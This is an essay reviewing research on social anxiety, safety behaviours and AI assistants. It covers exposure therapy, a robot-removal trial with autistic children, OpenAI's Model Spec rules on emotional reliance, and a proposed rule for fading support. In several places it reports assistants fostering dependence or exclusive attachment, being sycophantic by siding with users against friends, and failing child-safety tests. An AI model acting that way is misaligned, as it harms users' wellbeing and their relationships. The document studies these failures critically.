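Fear can also return in a third box, C, where the animal has had neither the original bad experience nor the harmless repetitions. According to *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment*, the memory of danger tends to prevail in a new place even when nothing there indicates whether it is safe. So people may carry fear from one place to another more readily than a sense of safety, which is a problem for anyone who practises at home and has to speak up at work.

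Suppose Martin's fear began at school, when a class laughed at one of his answers. He practises at his kitchen table, then has to speak in a meeting room. The classroom, kitchen and meeting room correspond to boxes A, B and C. Blakey and Abramowitz (2016) point out in *The effects of safety behaviors during exposure therapy for anxiety* that the setting also includes the time of day and the person's internal state. Martin practises in the evening, alone and fairly calm. On Thursday morning his heart is pounding, and he has had little practice at speaking in that state.

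In learning tasks that don't involve fear, typically only 45–65% of participants show renewal, according to *Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus Participates in Mediating the Renewal Effect*. These tasks are very different from a team meeting, so we can't use the figure to estimate how likely Martin's fear is to return.

Spreading practice over several settings seems to help. In *Multiple-context extinction strengthens fear suppression through hippocampal dopamine D2R-dependent memory updating*, mice that had the harmless repetitions in several boxes froze less by the third session than mice that stayed in one. *Learning, sleep replay and consolidation of contextual fear memories* describes a computer model in which practice in four settings left less fear in a new place than the same amount of practice in one. Martin could easily practise in his car, the canteen and the empty meeting room, but these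 all count as one setting if what matters most is that his partner is a machine. He would then need conversations with people to add another.

A reminder of practice may also help Martin. In *The impact of an extinction reminder on AAB renewal*, Gámez, Rojas-Iturria and Bernal-Gamboa (2025) taught college students that certain cues predicted certain outcomes, then that they no longer did. In a new setting, the old expectation returned less strongly if the students also saw something they associated with the second phase. Martin might carry a note about the day he went blank in the kitchen and his colleague stayed. An assistant on his phone could also remind him, but *Safety Learning in Anxiety, Pavlovian Conditioned Inhibition and COVID Concerns* notes that patients with anxiety disorders mention having their phone available as something that makes them feel safe. If Martin can speak up only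 when he has the assistant with him, he hasn't learned that speaking up is safe.

### When the assistant becomes a safety behaviour

Asking an assistant for help before a difficult conversation becomes a safety behaviour when its purpose is to prevent a disaster that was never likely. If Martin checks every message with an assistant because he thinks one clumsy phrase will turn his colleagues against him, he is doing in writing what he does when he rehearses a question word for word. Helen's request wasn't a safety behaviour, because her complaint really was too long, and in the happier version of her story she shortened it and then spoke to her colleague.

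*Sub-types of safety behaviours and their effects on social anxiety disorder* (Gray, Beierl and Clark, 2019) suggests that friendly reactions don't improve how socially anxious people see themselves partly because they credit the safety behaviour for those reactions. When a colleague replies warmly to a message the assistant polished, Martin can conclude that the assistant writes well and that his own words would have put her off.

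An experiment with schoolchildren comes close to testing this kind of checking. In *Self-focused attention and safety behaviours maintain social anxiety in adolescents* (2021), Leigh, Chiu and Clark asked 57 pupils aged 11 to 14, about half of them highly socially anxious, to have two five-minute conversations with a stranger. In one, the pupils had to watch themselves and decide whether each remark was good enough before making it. In the other, they had to concentrate on the other person and say whatever came to mind.

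Both groups felt more anxious when they monitored themselves. The socially anxious pupils rated their anxiety at 67 out of 100 on average, compared with 42 in the other conversation. Their partners enjoyed the monitored conversation less (50 against 64 out of 100), and an observer who didn't know which instructions the pupils had received rated it as going worse. The instructions combined checking with self-focus, so the experiment can't show how much harm each did. Someone checking a written message has time to think, so checking may not make a written exchange go worse.

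Gray and colleagues separated two kinds of safety behaviour in an experiment with 96 students, who talked in pairs. Some had to hold back by talking less, keeping still and avoiding talk about themselves. Others had to manage the impression they made, for example by picturing how they looked and checking how they were coming across. Holding back raised the students' own anxiety by about 14 points out of 100, compared with about 5 for managing their impression, and only holding back made their partners like them less. The researchers conclude that both kinds cause anxiety, but they pooled the two in that analysis, so the evidence that impression management alone causes anxiety is weaker.

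An assistant that polishes messages mostly helps users manage how they come across. Recipients may be happy with the results, and any harm is probably to the sender's confidence.

*Problematic Reliance on Generative AI in an Anxious Young Adult* (Armstrong, 2026) describes "Hailey", a woman in her mid-twenties with generalised anxiety disorder and depression. She used ChatGPT for about 90% of her professional emails and also for texts to people she was dating. She would ask whether a draft sounded aggressive, revise it and ask again. This reassured her at the time, but over two years she came to trust her own judgement less. She had once found essays easy, but now, she said, "I just stare at the screen and can't write a sentence." She thought she had lost confidence more than ability. A single case can't establish that ChatGPT caused this, especially since Hailey had long doubted herself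 and sought reassurance from other people.

Friends eventually tire of requests for reassurance, which limits how often an anxious person can ask. In *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Zaboski, Sugino and King (2026) use the term "therapeutic friction" for the discomfort, delay and uncertainty that people need during exposure therapy. They argue that a language model can remove this friction by answering at once, with apparent certainty, as often as the person asks. Their argument mainly concerns obsessive-compulsive disorder, and they acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens what people learn from exposure. If they are right, asking a model one question out of dread could do more harm than spending an hour editing text with it.

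Some people seem to learn from an assistant and then need it less. Wan and Hwang (2026), in *From Content to Strategy*, interviewed 26 people aged 19 to 30 who had asked AI for advice on conversations, mostly with partners, friends and family. With people close to them, they generally preferred to take an idea from the AI and find their own words. One interviewee, Jimmy, said he had absorbed what it taught him and could now handle similar situations on his own. About half thought AI had improved their relationships. This group tended to use it less over time, partly because they had learned from it and partly because they were wary of depending on it. Most of those who saw little or no effect wanted to keep using it.

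Another interviewee, Coco, sounded more like Hailey. She felt she communicated well only with AI, and wondered whether people would accept her without it. Jimmy sees the skill as his own, while Coco sees it as the machine's, though they may have received similar advice. Wan and Hwang relied on volunteers' accounts of their own lives and did not select people for social anxiety, so we can't tell from these interviews how often an anxious user would end up like Jimmy.

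### Keeping or dropping the aid

Exposure therapists have traditionally asked patients to give up safety behaviours. Rachman, Radomsky and Shafran questioned this rule in *Safety behaviour* (2008). They reviewed experiments in which being able to escape or use safety gear helped people lose their fear, and argued that careful use of safety behaviours can help, especially early in treatment. Someone who would never touch a spider with bare hands might do it in gloves and still discover that it doesn't attack. Similarly, someone too frightened to message a colleague alone might do it with an assistant's help and get a chance to see how the colleague responds.

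The evidence doesn't settle the question. Blakey and Abramowitz cite a 2016 meta-analysis by Meulders and colleagues that found no strong support for either adding or removing safety behaviours during exposure. Blakey and Abramowitz themselves think these behaviours generally interfere, because someone who feels protected is less surprised when nothing goes wrong and may not expect to be safe without the protection. But they advise therapists to fade safety behaviours as soon as patients are willing, which leaves room for some help at the start.

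On this advice, Martin might get help with his first message to a colleague and send the next one unchecked. Cognitive therapists similarly ask patients to have one conversation with their usual safety behaviours and another without them, then rate both. *‘I’m unlikeable, boring, weird, foolish, inferior, inadequate’* reports that patients usually feel less anxious without the safety behaviours. An assistant could suggest the same exercise with two messages, as long as it didn't offer to check the second.

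### The Qrobot trial

Meng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, tested a version of the assumption that people become more sociable when an aid relieves their anxiety. They studied 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had all been using Qrobot, a penguin-shaped desktop robot, for up to three months. The robot talks, tells stories and runs quizzes, and some families also used it for exercises in labelling emotions in pictures. The researchers randomly assigned 20 families to keep using the robot as usual and 20 to put it away, out of the child's sight and reach, for eight weeks.

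Guardians rated the children's social motivation (how far they seek, maintain and enjoy social contact), empathy and anxiety. The children rated their own anxiety and took a test of inferring feelings from pictures of people's eyes. By week eight, the researchers had usable data for 19 children who kept the robot and 18 who didn't. Higher scores are better on all the measures below except the two anxiety measures.

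| Measure | Robot kept: start | Robot kept: week 8 | Robot removed: start | Robot removed: week 8 | Difference at week 8 (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social motivation (guardian) | 35.1 | 30.2 | 32.8 | 41.2 | 1.75, better with removal |
| Emotion understanding (test) | 13.8 | 13.3 | 13.8 | 16.6 | 1.08, better with removal |
| Empathy (guardian) | 37.4 | 34.9 | 34.8 | 40.6 | 0.90, better with removal |
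| Anxiety (guardian) | 37.8 | 32.6 | 40.4 | 40.2 | 0.92, better with the robot |
| Anxiety (child) | 64.0 | 40.2 | 69.2 | 68.8 | 2.30, better with the robot |

All five differences were statistically significant. The robot seems to have calmed the children who kept it, but their social motivation and empathy scores fell. They rated its ease of use 98 out of 100, so difficulty using it doesn't explain the result. Taking the robot away didn't appear to cause lasting distress. One guardian said the child asked for it a few times and adapted after about a week.

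In interviews, one mother said her son retreated to a corner with the robot when guests came. Another boy could answer the robot's questions about emotions but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. In the families without the robot, one boy began bringing picture books to his parents, and a girl covered her mother with a blanket and told her to rest.

Effects this large in such a small trial call for caution. Guardians knew whether the robot had been removed, and some may have looked for improvements afterwards. The eyes test is less open to this problem because the children took it themselves and researchers scored it. Its results also favoured removal. By chance, the children who lost the robot had a longer history of autism on average (21 months against 15), but the results were much the same after adjusting for this and for age.

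Removing the robot also changed family life. Of the 18 guardians in that group, 11 described more shared activities, such as reading or playing outdoors, and 9 described more time with a tablet or television. The extra attention from parents may have produced some or all of the social gains. If so, removing the robot still helped by prompting that attention, but a family could also read together more and keep the robot. Nobody logged how long the children spent with the robot or with people, so the trial can't show that one displaced the other.

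Because the children had used the robot earlier, their gains have two possible explanations. The robot may have been holding them back, or it may have taught them something they began to use with people only after it was gone. In the second case, the robot was useful as a temporary support but should have been removed sooner. A group of autistic children who had never owned a robot would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

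A second report of the same trial raises doubts about the data. *Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the removal group's final social motivation score as 37.2 instead of 41.2, which would reduce the effect from 1.75 to about 1.3. It also reports that 44 children enrolled and 40 finished, 21 of them in the removal group, whereas the first paper reports 40 enrolled and 18 with usable data in that group. The figure of 21 may be an error, because the second report's test statistic for social motivation fits a group of 18. More worryingly, the second report cites a scale of motivation in sport as the source of the social motivation questionnaire. This may just be a wrong reference, but it leaves unclear which questions guardians answered, and the largest social gain in the trial depends on those answers.

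### From children with a robot to adults with a language model

Even if the figures are right, we can't use them to estimate how much an anxious adult would gain by giving up an assistant. Many autistic children have trouble reading other people's feelings, whereas Martin may read them well enough but fear what he finds. When a child's robot is gone, a parent is there to open the picture book. If Martin lives alone and closes the app, he may just spend the evening without talking to anyone. The technology differs too, since a language model can play an impatient colleague or suggest that he talk to a real one.

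Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment is a closer match in some respects, because it involved adults who used ChatGPT. Its effects on loneliness and in-person contact were much smaller than those in the Qrobot trial. But most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone loses a machine that calms their fear of people.

The Qrobot trial gives developers a reason to measure comfort and transfer separately. But the two need not conflict in adults as they seem to have in these children. Fear keeps Martin eating lunch in his car, so less anxiety might well lead to more company. A trial with people like him could have the opposite result.

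## How an assistant can direct a user towards other people

However well rehearsal goes, Martin eventually has to close the app and speak to somebody. In a handoff, an assistant directs its user from the conversation to a particular person or a real situation. Advising a user to "talk to someone" is similar but much less helpful.

Suppose Martin tells an assistant one evening that his colleagues have gone for a drink and he has driven home. The assistant replies that this sounds lonely, and that it might help to talk to a friend, a relative or a therapist. He thanks it and asks about something else. The advice is sensible, but he has heard it before. He still has to choose whom to talk to, find an occasion and think of something to say, which are the parts he dreads.

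In another version, the assistant asks whether there is anyone he would have liked to sit next to. He mentions the woman who told him about her dog, and the assistant asks what he could say to her tomorrow. He writes that he could ask how the dog is, but she'll probably give him a one-word answer. "Then tomorrow you'll find out," the assistant replies. "Let's leave it there tonight, and I'll ask you about it next time." On Friday he reports that she showed him eleven photographs and that the conversation made him late for a meeting.

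### The steps of a handoff

In the second version, the assistant noticed that a person could help and asked Martin who was available. They agreed on one small act, and the assistant helped him prepare it, ended the conversation and later asked what had happened. Exposure therapists do much the same when they choose a situation with a patient, ask the patient to predict what will happen and compare the prediction with the outcome. This similarity is some reason to expect the steps to work, but a trial of the steps would be stronger evidence.

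Noticing when to suggest another person is difficult because the cue may come in a request about something else. When people in the deactivation experiment lost their AI assistants, some got a recipe from a relative instead, so even a question about soup could be a chance to suggest asking someone. But an assistant that did this every time would be very annoying. It could reasonably wait until a user says they are lonely, describes a difficulty with a particular person, or brings back a problem they had already prepared to deal with, as when Helen returns on Monday evening with the same complaint about the same colleague.

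Anthropic's analysis of guidance conversations showed that most users don't mention who is available to them, so the assistant has to ask. If it just lists friends, family and professionals, the user may have none of them.

The user should choose an act that involves a particular person and time. "Make more friends" is too vague for Martin to do on Thursday. If he thinks asking about the dog is too much, he could say good morning and wait for a reply. It also helps if he predicts what will happen, for example "she'll give me a one-word answer", as in exposure therapy.

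Preparation should be brief. Helen needed to shorten a long complaint, and two sentences were enough. Martin needs one opening line at most, because anything longer would become the word-for-word rehearsal he is trying to give up.

Ending the conversation matters because Martin can keep talking to the assistant instead of contacting someone. Each further message gives him a little more comfort and another reason to wait. Once he has a plan, the assistant can stop asking questions and offering more help, while still replying if he writes.

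When the assistant later asks what happened, it should ask about the colleague rather than the rehearsal. If Martin didn't speak to her, the assistant can find out whether she was away or he lost his nerve. If he lost his nerve, it can suggest something smaller. The assistant can only follow up if it remembers earlier conversations or Martin brings the subject up. Check-ins also give him a reason to come back to the assistant, so they should become rarer as he improves.

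### What developers say they aim for

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, the document in which OpenAI sets out how it intends its models to behave, includes a section headed "Respect real-world ties" (OpenAI, 2025). Under this section, the assistant should help people, including those who treat it as a companion, stay connected to the world around them. It may not enter into a relationship that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". The section has the highest level of authority in the document, so neither users nor companies building on OpenAI's models can switch it off. OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow the Spec.

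The sample replies show that the rule mainly stops an assistant from competing with people and doesn't require it to send users to them. When one user feels like giving up on friends who never understand them, the approved reply suggests telling the friends how the user feels or talking to someone else they trust, but it doesn't ask which friend or when. When another user feels a little lonely tonight, the approved reply offers sympathy and a chat and asks what would help most, but it mentions no other person. In the reply that OpenAI rejects, the assistant wishes it could hold the user and calls them special.

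OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives a more direct example, in which a user likes talking to AI more than to real people. ChatGPT replies that it is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them", and that the user deserves connection with others too. It then asks why talking to ChatGPT feels easier. The answer might reveal a fear that a later handoff could address, but the reply suggests no action, and its closing question keeps the conversation going. The approved replies about loneliness and the disappointing friends also end with questions.

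In conversations about mental health, OpenAI's 2025 Spec also tells the assistant never to "change or quit the conversation", which is hard to reconcile with handing the user off to other people. The rule makes sense for someone in danger. Martin's dread of small talk is not an emergency, but many conversations fall between the two. An assistant could respect both aims by winding down the conversation only when the user is calm and has a plan, and by answering if the user writes again.

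OpenAI has since replaced this text. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which it published on 29 October 2026, announced a version built around five values. One of them is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged them philosophically and practically similar, but the wording of any one section may still have changed.

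OpenAI's rules for teenagers go further. *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (December 2025) introduced principles for users aged 13 to 17, and one of their four commitments is to promote real-world support "by encouraging offline relationships and trusted resources". The American Psychological Association, which reviewed a draft, commented that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance them with human interaction.

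In August 2026, OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT that is not allowed to suggest it has personal feelings for the user (Elgan, 2026, *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*). Elgan takes this as proof that the company could protect adults in the same way and chooses not to. The written rules for teens and adults differ less than that implies, because the 2025 Spec already lists declaring a special connection to an adult user as a violation. But written rules are weak evidence of how a product behaves. In October, Bonifacic (2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*) reported that Common Sense Media, a child safety group, had tested the teen version, found failures in five areas and called it an unacceptable risk.

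Anthropic's most specific published aim is for Claude to point people who mention thoughts of suicide or self-harm towards helplines, mental health professionals, or trusted friends or family. A separate, smaller model scans conversations on Claude.ai and can trigger a banner listing local services from a network covering more than 170 countries. Such a system can direct someone to a trained listener, but it wouldn't obviously help Martin, who isn't in crisis and wants somebody to have lunch with.

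### How often replies follow the rules

OpenAI measures how often ChatGPT follows its policy on emotional reliance, defined as signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, wellbeing or obligations. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed potentially heightened attachment. After an update to GPT-5 in October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 80% fewer replies fell short of the policy in actual use. On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, the updated model complied 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the August version.

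Clinicians found a smaller improvement than the automated test showed, where failures fell by about 95%. They reviewed 507 replies to challenging conversations and judged that the new model gave 42% fewer undesirable ones than GPT-4o. The two figures needn't match, because the comparisons used different older models. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that language models graded the automated test, and clinicians grading the same replies might have found a smaller improvement.

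Clinicians also disagreed with each other, reaching the same verdict 71–77% of the time on replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance. Two people who each called 80% of replies acceptable at random would agree 68% of the time ($0.8^2 + 0.2^2$), so this is less agreement than it sounds. Professionals evidently don't share a clear idea of what a good reply looks like, and a model trained to satisfy one may disappoint another.

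OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports newer scores for two models, Sol and Luna, that went into ChatGPT in August 2026. One test simulates a long conversation with a user who tries to draw out bad replies, and every reply counts towards the score. Another applies the stricter rules for teenagers to difficult cases. A score of 1 means no reply broke the policy.

| Emotional-reliance test | Earlier model | Updated models |
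|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations, October 2025 | 0.507 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 0.976 (GPT-5, October 2025) |
| Simulated conversations, August 2026 | 0.989 (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | 0.961 (Sol), 0.965 (Luna) |
| Under-18 rules, August 2026 | 0.937 (GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026) | 0.921 (Sol), 0.927 (Luna) |

The tests differ, so scores are comparable only within a row. In the simulated conversations, the share of bad replies rose from 1.1% to 3.9% with Sol. OpenAI did not find this difference statistically significant, and saw no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the model with real users. The tests use deliberately hard cases, so these figures don't measure how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use.

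All of them score replies, and none measures whether a user saw more of other people. They also reward assistants for avoiding a fault, so one that never encouraged exclusive attachment could get full marks without ever mentioning another person, even if Martin kept eating lunch in his car.

### Bringing in a third person

Designers can make contacting another person part of the task. In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) propose a series of screens for companion chatbots. The first reviews what the user has recently managed with other people, such as being patient with a classmate. The second suggests contacting a friend they haven't talked to for a while, and the third lets them write and send that friend a message in the app. OpenAI's sample replies don't take the user as far as sending a message.

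The last screen carries a risk for someone like Hailey, who came to distrust any sentence that ChatGPT hadn't checked. If the app also polishes her message, she may credit the app when her friend replies warmly. It would be better to give her an empty text box and let her write without help, or just open her usual messaging program.

Some tasks need a second person from the start. If Helen asks how to make her grandmother's soup, an assistant can give her a recipe and add that her sister may remember what their grandmother did differently. Helen has her recipe whether or not she calls, and she now has a reason to call other than loneliness. Someone who finds it impossible to say they wanted to talk may still manage to ask whether their grandmother used dill.

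When the user is a child, the other person is often a parent. In the Qrobot trial, many families did more together once the robot was gone. A robot that asked the child to fetch a parent for the second half of a story might lead families to spend some of that time together without the robot being absent for eight weeks. This would depend on a parent being free, and some families may have bought the robot because no one was free to spend time with the child.

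The person the user contacts may not have agreed to be involved. A friend who learns that an app prompted the call may feel that the user was just completing a task. Requests that would make sense without the assistant, like the one about the soup, mostly avoid this problem.

### Ending a companion relationship

A user with a close attachment to a companion chatbot needs more than a suggestion to call someone. Poonsiriwong and colleagues used posts from five Reddit communities to study how such relationships end. The endings included deleted apps, model updates that changed a companion's personality, and services that shut down. People who had chosen to leave tended to write as though the matter were settled, while those who blamed the company often kept trying to restore the companion they remembered.

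Some users had left their AI companions for other people. One wrote that a companion had helped them realise they were transgender and given them the confidence to come out, and that they then ended the relationship so as not to hide "in a digital space". Another used an ordinary AI assistant to help them give up a companion and draw up rules for doing so, such as not sending a last message and not looking for a replacement. This user thought that not dealing with it alone had mattered most.

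Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew on these posts to design a way for users to end their time with a companion app. When a user does something like contacting a friend despite social anxiety, the app invites them to consider finishing. The companion, drawn as a cloud so that users don't expect it to be permanent, may also propose an ending. It tells the user that the things they practised "leave with you, not with me". The user then looks back over the conversations they started and the friendships they kept up.

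The posts are better evidence for the invitation than for having the companion propose the ending, because people coped well with endings they had chosen themselves. An ending proposed by the chatbot is not the same, even if the user can decline it, and users in these communities already describe companions breaking up with them. The comparison is also open to selection bias, because people who decide to leave may already have had more going on elsewhere. Poonsiriwong and colleagues present the designs as material for discussion and have not tested them on users.

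If a first phone call to a friend leads to a proposal to take away the companion, a user who wants to keep it might also stop reporting such calls, or stop making them. Waiting until the friendship has lasted a few weeks would reduce this risk.

### When redirection feels like rejection

If an assistant advises a lonely person to call a friend, they may conclude that it has had enough of them. This is a particular risk with people who turned to a chatbot because they feared burdening their friends. In the most serious case, when a user mentions suicide, OpenAI's 2025 Spec rejects a reply that begins by disclaiming any expertise and encouraging them to find a therapist. The approved reply first acknowledges their pain, then suggests talking to someone they trust and gives crisis lines.

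Anthropic trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to push back more when users were wrong, and found in testing that this could feel excessive. It reduced this tendency in Opus 4.5, which then did worse at correcting course in conversations that had already gone wrong. Anthropic describes this as a trade-off between warmth and excessive agreement. Developers may face similar complaints if they make an assistant more insistent about human contact, although disagreeing with users is different from directing them to other people.

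Agreeing on a purpose at the start makes the end of a conversation less personal. If Helen wants help with two sentences for Tuesday, the conversation can end when she has them. Someone who came for company hasn't agreed on a purpose like this, so the assistant should probably talk with them for a while and ask about other people once, towards the end. Endings are harder if the assistant is effusive. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who had talked to the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended.

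An experiment could randomly assign users to a generic line, a full handoff or neither, then count how many contacted somebody and how many stopped using the assistant. If it measured only satisfaction, a successful handoff could look like a failure.

### Users with nobody safe to turn to

Some users, like the Elon respondent isolated by poor health, may have no one to contact. Others have people nearby but can't safely confide in them. Some users in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' study described an AI companion as the only place where they could explore their gender identity, sexuality or mental health. The researchers concede that designing AI to move users towards people "assumes destinations that may not exist for all users".

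Asking a user who is available at least reveals whether they have anyone to turn to, which a generic suggestion to reach out to someone does not. If they have nobody, the assistant could suggest a place instead, such as a weekly class where the same people attend and nobody has to confide in anyone. Someone who can't leave home might prefer an online group. Some users will have no good option for months, and the assistant should then offer what help it can without bringing the subject up every evening.

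Directing a user to the wrong person can do harm. Advising a woman to talk things over with a controlling partner may put her in danger, and "a trusted adult" is poor advice for a teenager who is afraid of the only adults at home. The assistant knows these people only from the user's account. It may send someone back to an abuser if it doubts that account too much, but if it accepts the account too readily, it repeats the mistake that Anthropic found in Claude's relationship advice and sides with the user against a friend over something as minor as a late reply.

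If a user is afraid of what somebody might do to them, the assistant should take that at face value and help them find another person or a specialist service to turn to. If they are disappointed in a friend, it can ask what happened and whether the friend knows. Friends who "never understand me" may be unkind, or they may not have heard what is wrong, and talking to them is one way to find out.

### Adults who prefer an AI's company

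An adult may have friends, know how to reach them and still prefer to spend the evening with a chatbot. People also spend evenings reading novels or gardening, and nobody directs them to other people instead. The 2025 Spec gives some support to respecting that choice. It forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, and its approved reply to a user with romantic feelings for the assistant is that this is fine if their relationships and the rest of their life don't suffer.

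The October 2026 version is more explicit about when help becomes interference. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants", because such a model substitutes its own judgement for the user's. The model may still raise things a person might care about on reflection. On that reading, an assistant can mention that a user used to talk about their brother a lot and ask whether they miss him, but it shouldn't deliberately make itself duller in the evenings to get them to ring him.

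However, using the product may shape the preference. In the trial that Shi and colleagues analysed, people who discussed personal matters with ChatGPT for four weeks became more inclined to take their problems to an AI. Someone who says they would rather talk to a chatbot might have answered differently a few months earlier. But this argument can justify overruling almost anybody, since friends and habits also shape our preferences, and we don't usually treat a preference as invalid because of how it formed.

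Before new users form any habits, an assistant could ask them how often, if at all, they would like it to suggest involving other people. If a user later wants the suggestions to stop, the assistant can remind them of their first answer, ask what has changed, and then do as they say.

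## How support can be withdrawn as the user improves

Martin asked his colleague about her dog after an evening of help from an assistant. If he needs that much help before every such conversation, he has more contact with people than when he ate lunch in his car, but only while he has the assistant. Fading, or gradually withdrawing the help, is meant to let him keep having these conversations without it.

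### What makes help a scaffold

The idea of scaffolding comes from *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving*, a 1976 paper in which David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross studied a tutor helping children aged three to five build a pyramid from wooden blocks. In *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)*, a review of research on AI safety for young people, Saha, Yu and Wang (2026) summarise the 1976 paper's definition of scaffolding as temporary help matched to what the learner can almost do alone.

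*Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists three properties of scaffolding that other help may lack. The help depends on what the learner has just shown they can do (contingency), it shrinks over time, and the learner gradually takes over responsibility for the task.

A contingent assistant would stop offering Martin a script for saying good morning if he already does it without trouble. Responsibility is easier to overlook, because an assistant could stop writing Martin's opening lines but still choose whom he should talk to and tell him afterwards how it went. He has taken over responsibility when he notices for himself that a colleague is alone in the kitchen, decides to go in, and works out afterwards what he might do differently.

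### Fading prompts and worked examples

Behaviour therapists were gradually withdrawing their help, a practice called fading, long before chatbots existed. A therapist teaching a child to wash her hands might first guide her hands to the tap, later only touch her elbow, then point, and finally wait. Others start with the least help and add more only if the child does nothing, or keep the same prompt but wait a little longer each time before giving it.

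These methods guard against prompt dependence, in which the prompt itself becomes the signal to act. The child washes her hands when the therapist points, whether or not they are dirty. Martin could develop the same problem with an assistant that messages him every morning to suggest a conversation. He needs to respond to seeing a colleague by the kettle, without a notification.

Tutors do something similar with worked examples, problems with the solution written out. *From Pilots to Practices* (2025), a review of AI in computer science teaching, describes the usual way of fading them, from complete examples to partly completed problems to independent practice. *Preparing Unprepared Students For Future Learning* (2023) summarises a study by Schwonke and colleagues in which students who had faded examples learned geometry more efficiently, and understood its principles better, than students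 who had only supportive tutoring. The same paper cites evidence that examples help most at the beginning and that students probably stop paying attention to them later.

A fixed schedule reduces help at planned times, regardless of how the learner performs. In *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built one for people learning chest compressions. Trainees wore a headset that displayed their depth and speed on the manikin's chest, and the manikin pushed back to correct them. They had full help in the first of three training rounds. In the second, they got help only when they made clear mistakes, and in the third they got only brief warnings.

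The help is reduced because strong guidance can improve performance while it lasts but leave learners relying on it. One instructor whom Dong and colleagues interviewed noticed that novices practising chest compressions kept a steady rhythm with a metronome, then drifted once it was gone. Anyone who tested them only with the metronome on would have missed the problem. Talking to a colleague is very different from doing chest compressions, but Martin could similarly do well only while he has a script.

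An adaptive schedule reduces help when the learner seems ready. In *The expertise reversal effect and worked examples in tutored problem solving* (2010), Salden, Aleven and colleagues compared adaptive and fixed fading in one laboratory and one classroom experiment. They found evidence that students learned more when software faded the examples according to each student's understanding. This supports adaptive fading where a program can judge understanding from the learner's answers. An assistant can't observe how a user gets on with other people, so the finding is weaker support for adaptive fading there.

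### A tutor that fades within a conversation

Hou and colleagues built an AI programming tutor that adjusts its help from message to message. When a learner gets stuck on a decision, such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount, the tutor first names the decision and points to where the answer lies. If that doesn't help, it gives a specific hint, and then works through a similar but smaller problem. If the learner still hasn't used the help, the tutor settles that one decision and moves on. With $r_t$ for the level of help at turn $t$, the rule is

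$$r_{t+1} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the learner used the help} \\ r_t + 1 & \text{if the tutor gave help and the learner did not use it} \\ r_t & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

So help builds up one step at a time but drops to the lightest level as soon as the learner responds to it.

In the experiment, 131 adults used the adaptive tutor for one task, an assistant that answered everything for another, and a tutor that only asked questions for a third. The adaptive tutor frustrated them less than the question-only one. It also gave away the full answer in only one session in sixteen, compared with one in six for the question-only tutor, which did so when people were about to give up. But Hou and colleagues did not test whether anyone could program better afterwards without a tutor. Their results show that a language model can raise and lower its help during a task, but not that people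 come to need less of it.

It was hard to decide when a learner had used the help, because learners often didn't answer the tutor's question, and some just claimed to have finished. Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions when the tutor reduced its help and checked whether it later had to give the answer. Reducing help worked when the learner's message addressed the decision they were stuck on. This suggests that an assistant should ask Martin what his colleague said about the dog, rather than whether he spoke to her.

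### A fading rule for Martin

The rule below is an illustration of how an assistant could fade its help with conversations. Nobody has tested it. It has five levels of support:

| Level | What the assistant provides |
|---|---|
| 4 | A script and a role-play |
| 3 | A role-play |
| 2 | Short prompts, such as "What could you ask her?" |
| 1 | A check-in afterwards |
| 0 | Nothing |

Martin and the assistant agree on one real conversation at a time. He has made the attempt if he speaks to the person, however badly it goes, because he can control whether he speaks but not how they respond. After each planned attempt, the assistant updates his level:

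```
start with level = 4 and count = 0

after each planned attempt:
    if Martin made the attempt:
        add 1 to count
        if count is 2:
            lower level by 1 (but not below 0)
            set count to 0
    if Martin avoided the attempt:
        raise level by 1 (but not above 4)
        set count to 0
```

Suppose his next eight attempts go done, done, done, avoided, done, done, done, done:

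| Attempt | Result | Count afterwards | Level afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Done | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | Done | 0 (after reaching 2) | 3 |
| 3 | Done | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | Avoided | 0 | 4 |
| 5 | Done | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | Done | 0 (after reaching 2) | 3 |
| 7 | Done | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | Done | 0 (after reaching 2) | 2 |

Martin ends at level 2, with short prompts and no script or role-play. He made seven of the eight attempts, but lost a good deal of progress by avoiding the other one. Eight in a row would have taken him to level 0.

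To see how strict this rule is, let $p$ be the chance that Martin makes any given attempt, and assume for simplicity that it stays the same from one attempt to the next. From a count of 0, his level drops only if he makes the next two attempts, which happens with probability $p^2$. Otherwise it rises, unless he is already at level 4. Drops and rises are equally likely when $p^2 = 0.5$, or $p \approx 0.71$.

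If Martin makes 80% of his attempts, the next change in help is a reduction 64% of the time, and he tends to drift towards no help. At 60%, that falls to 36%, and he drifts back towards scripts and role-play. That makes sense if the extra help gets him to speak more often. If he would make 60% of his attempts with or without it, he could spend months near level 4 with no benefit. An assistant using such a rule should check whether Martin makes more of his attempts at higher levels of help, and try something else if he doesn't.

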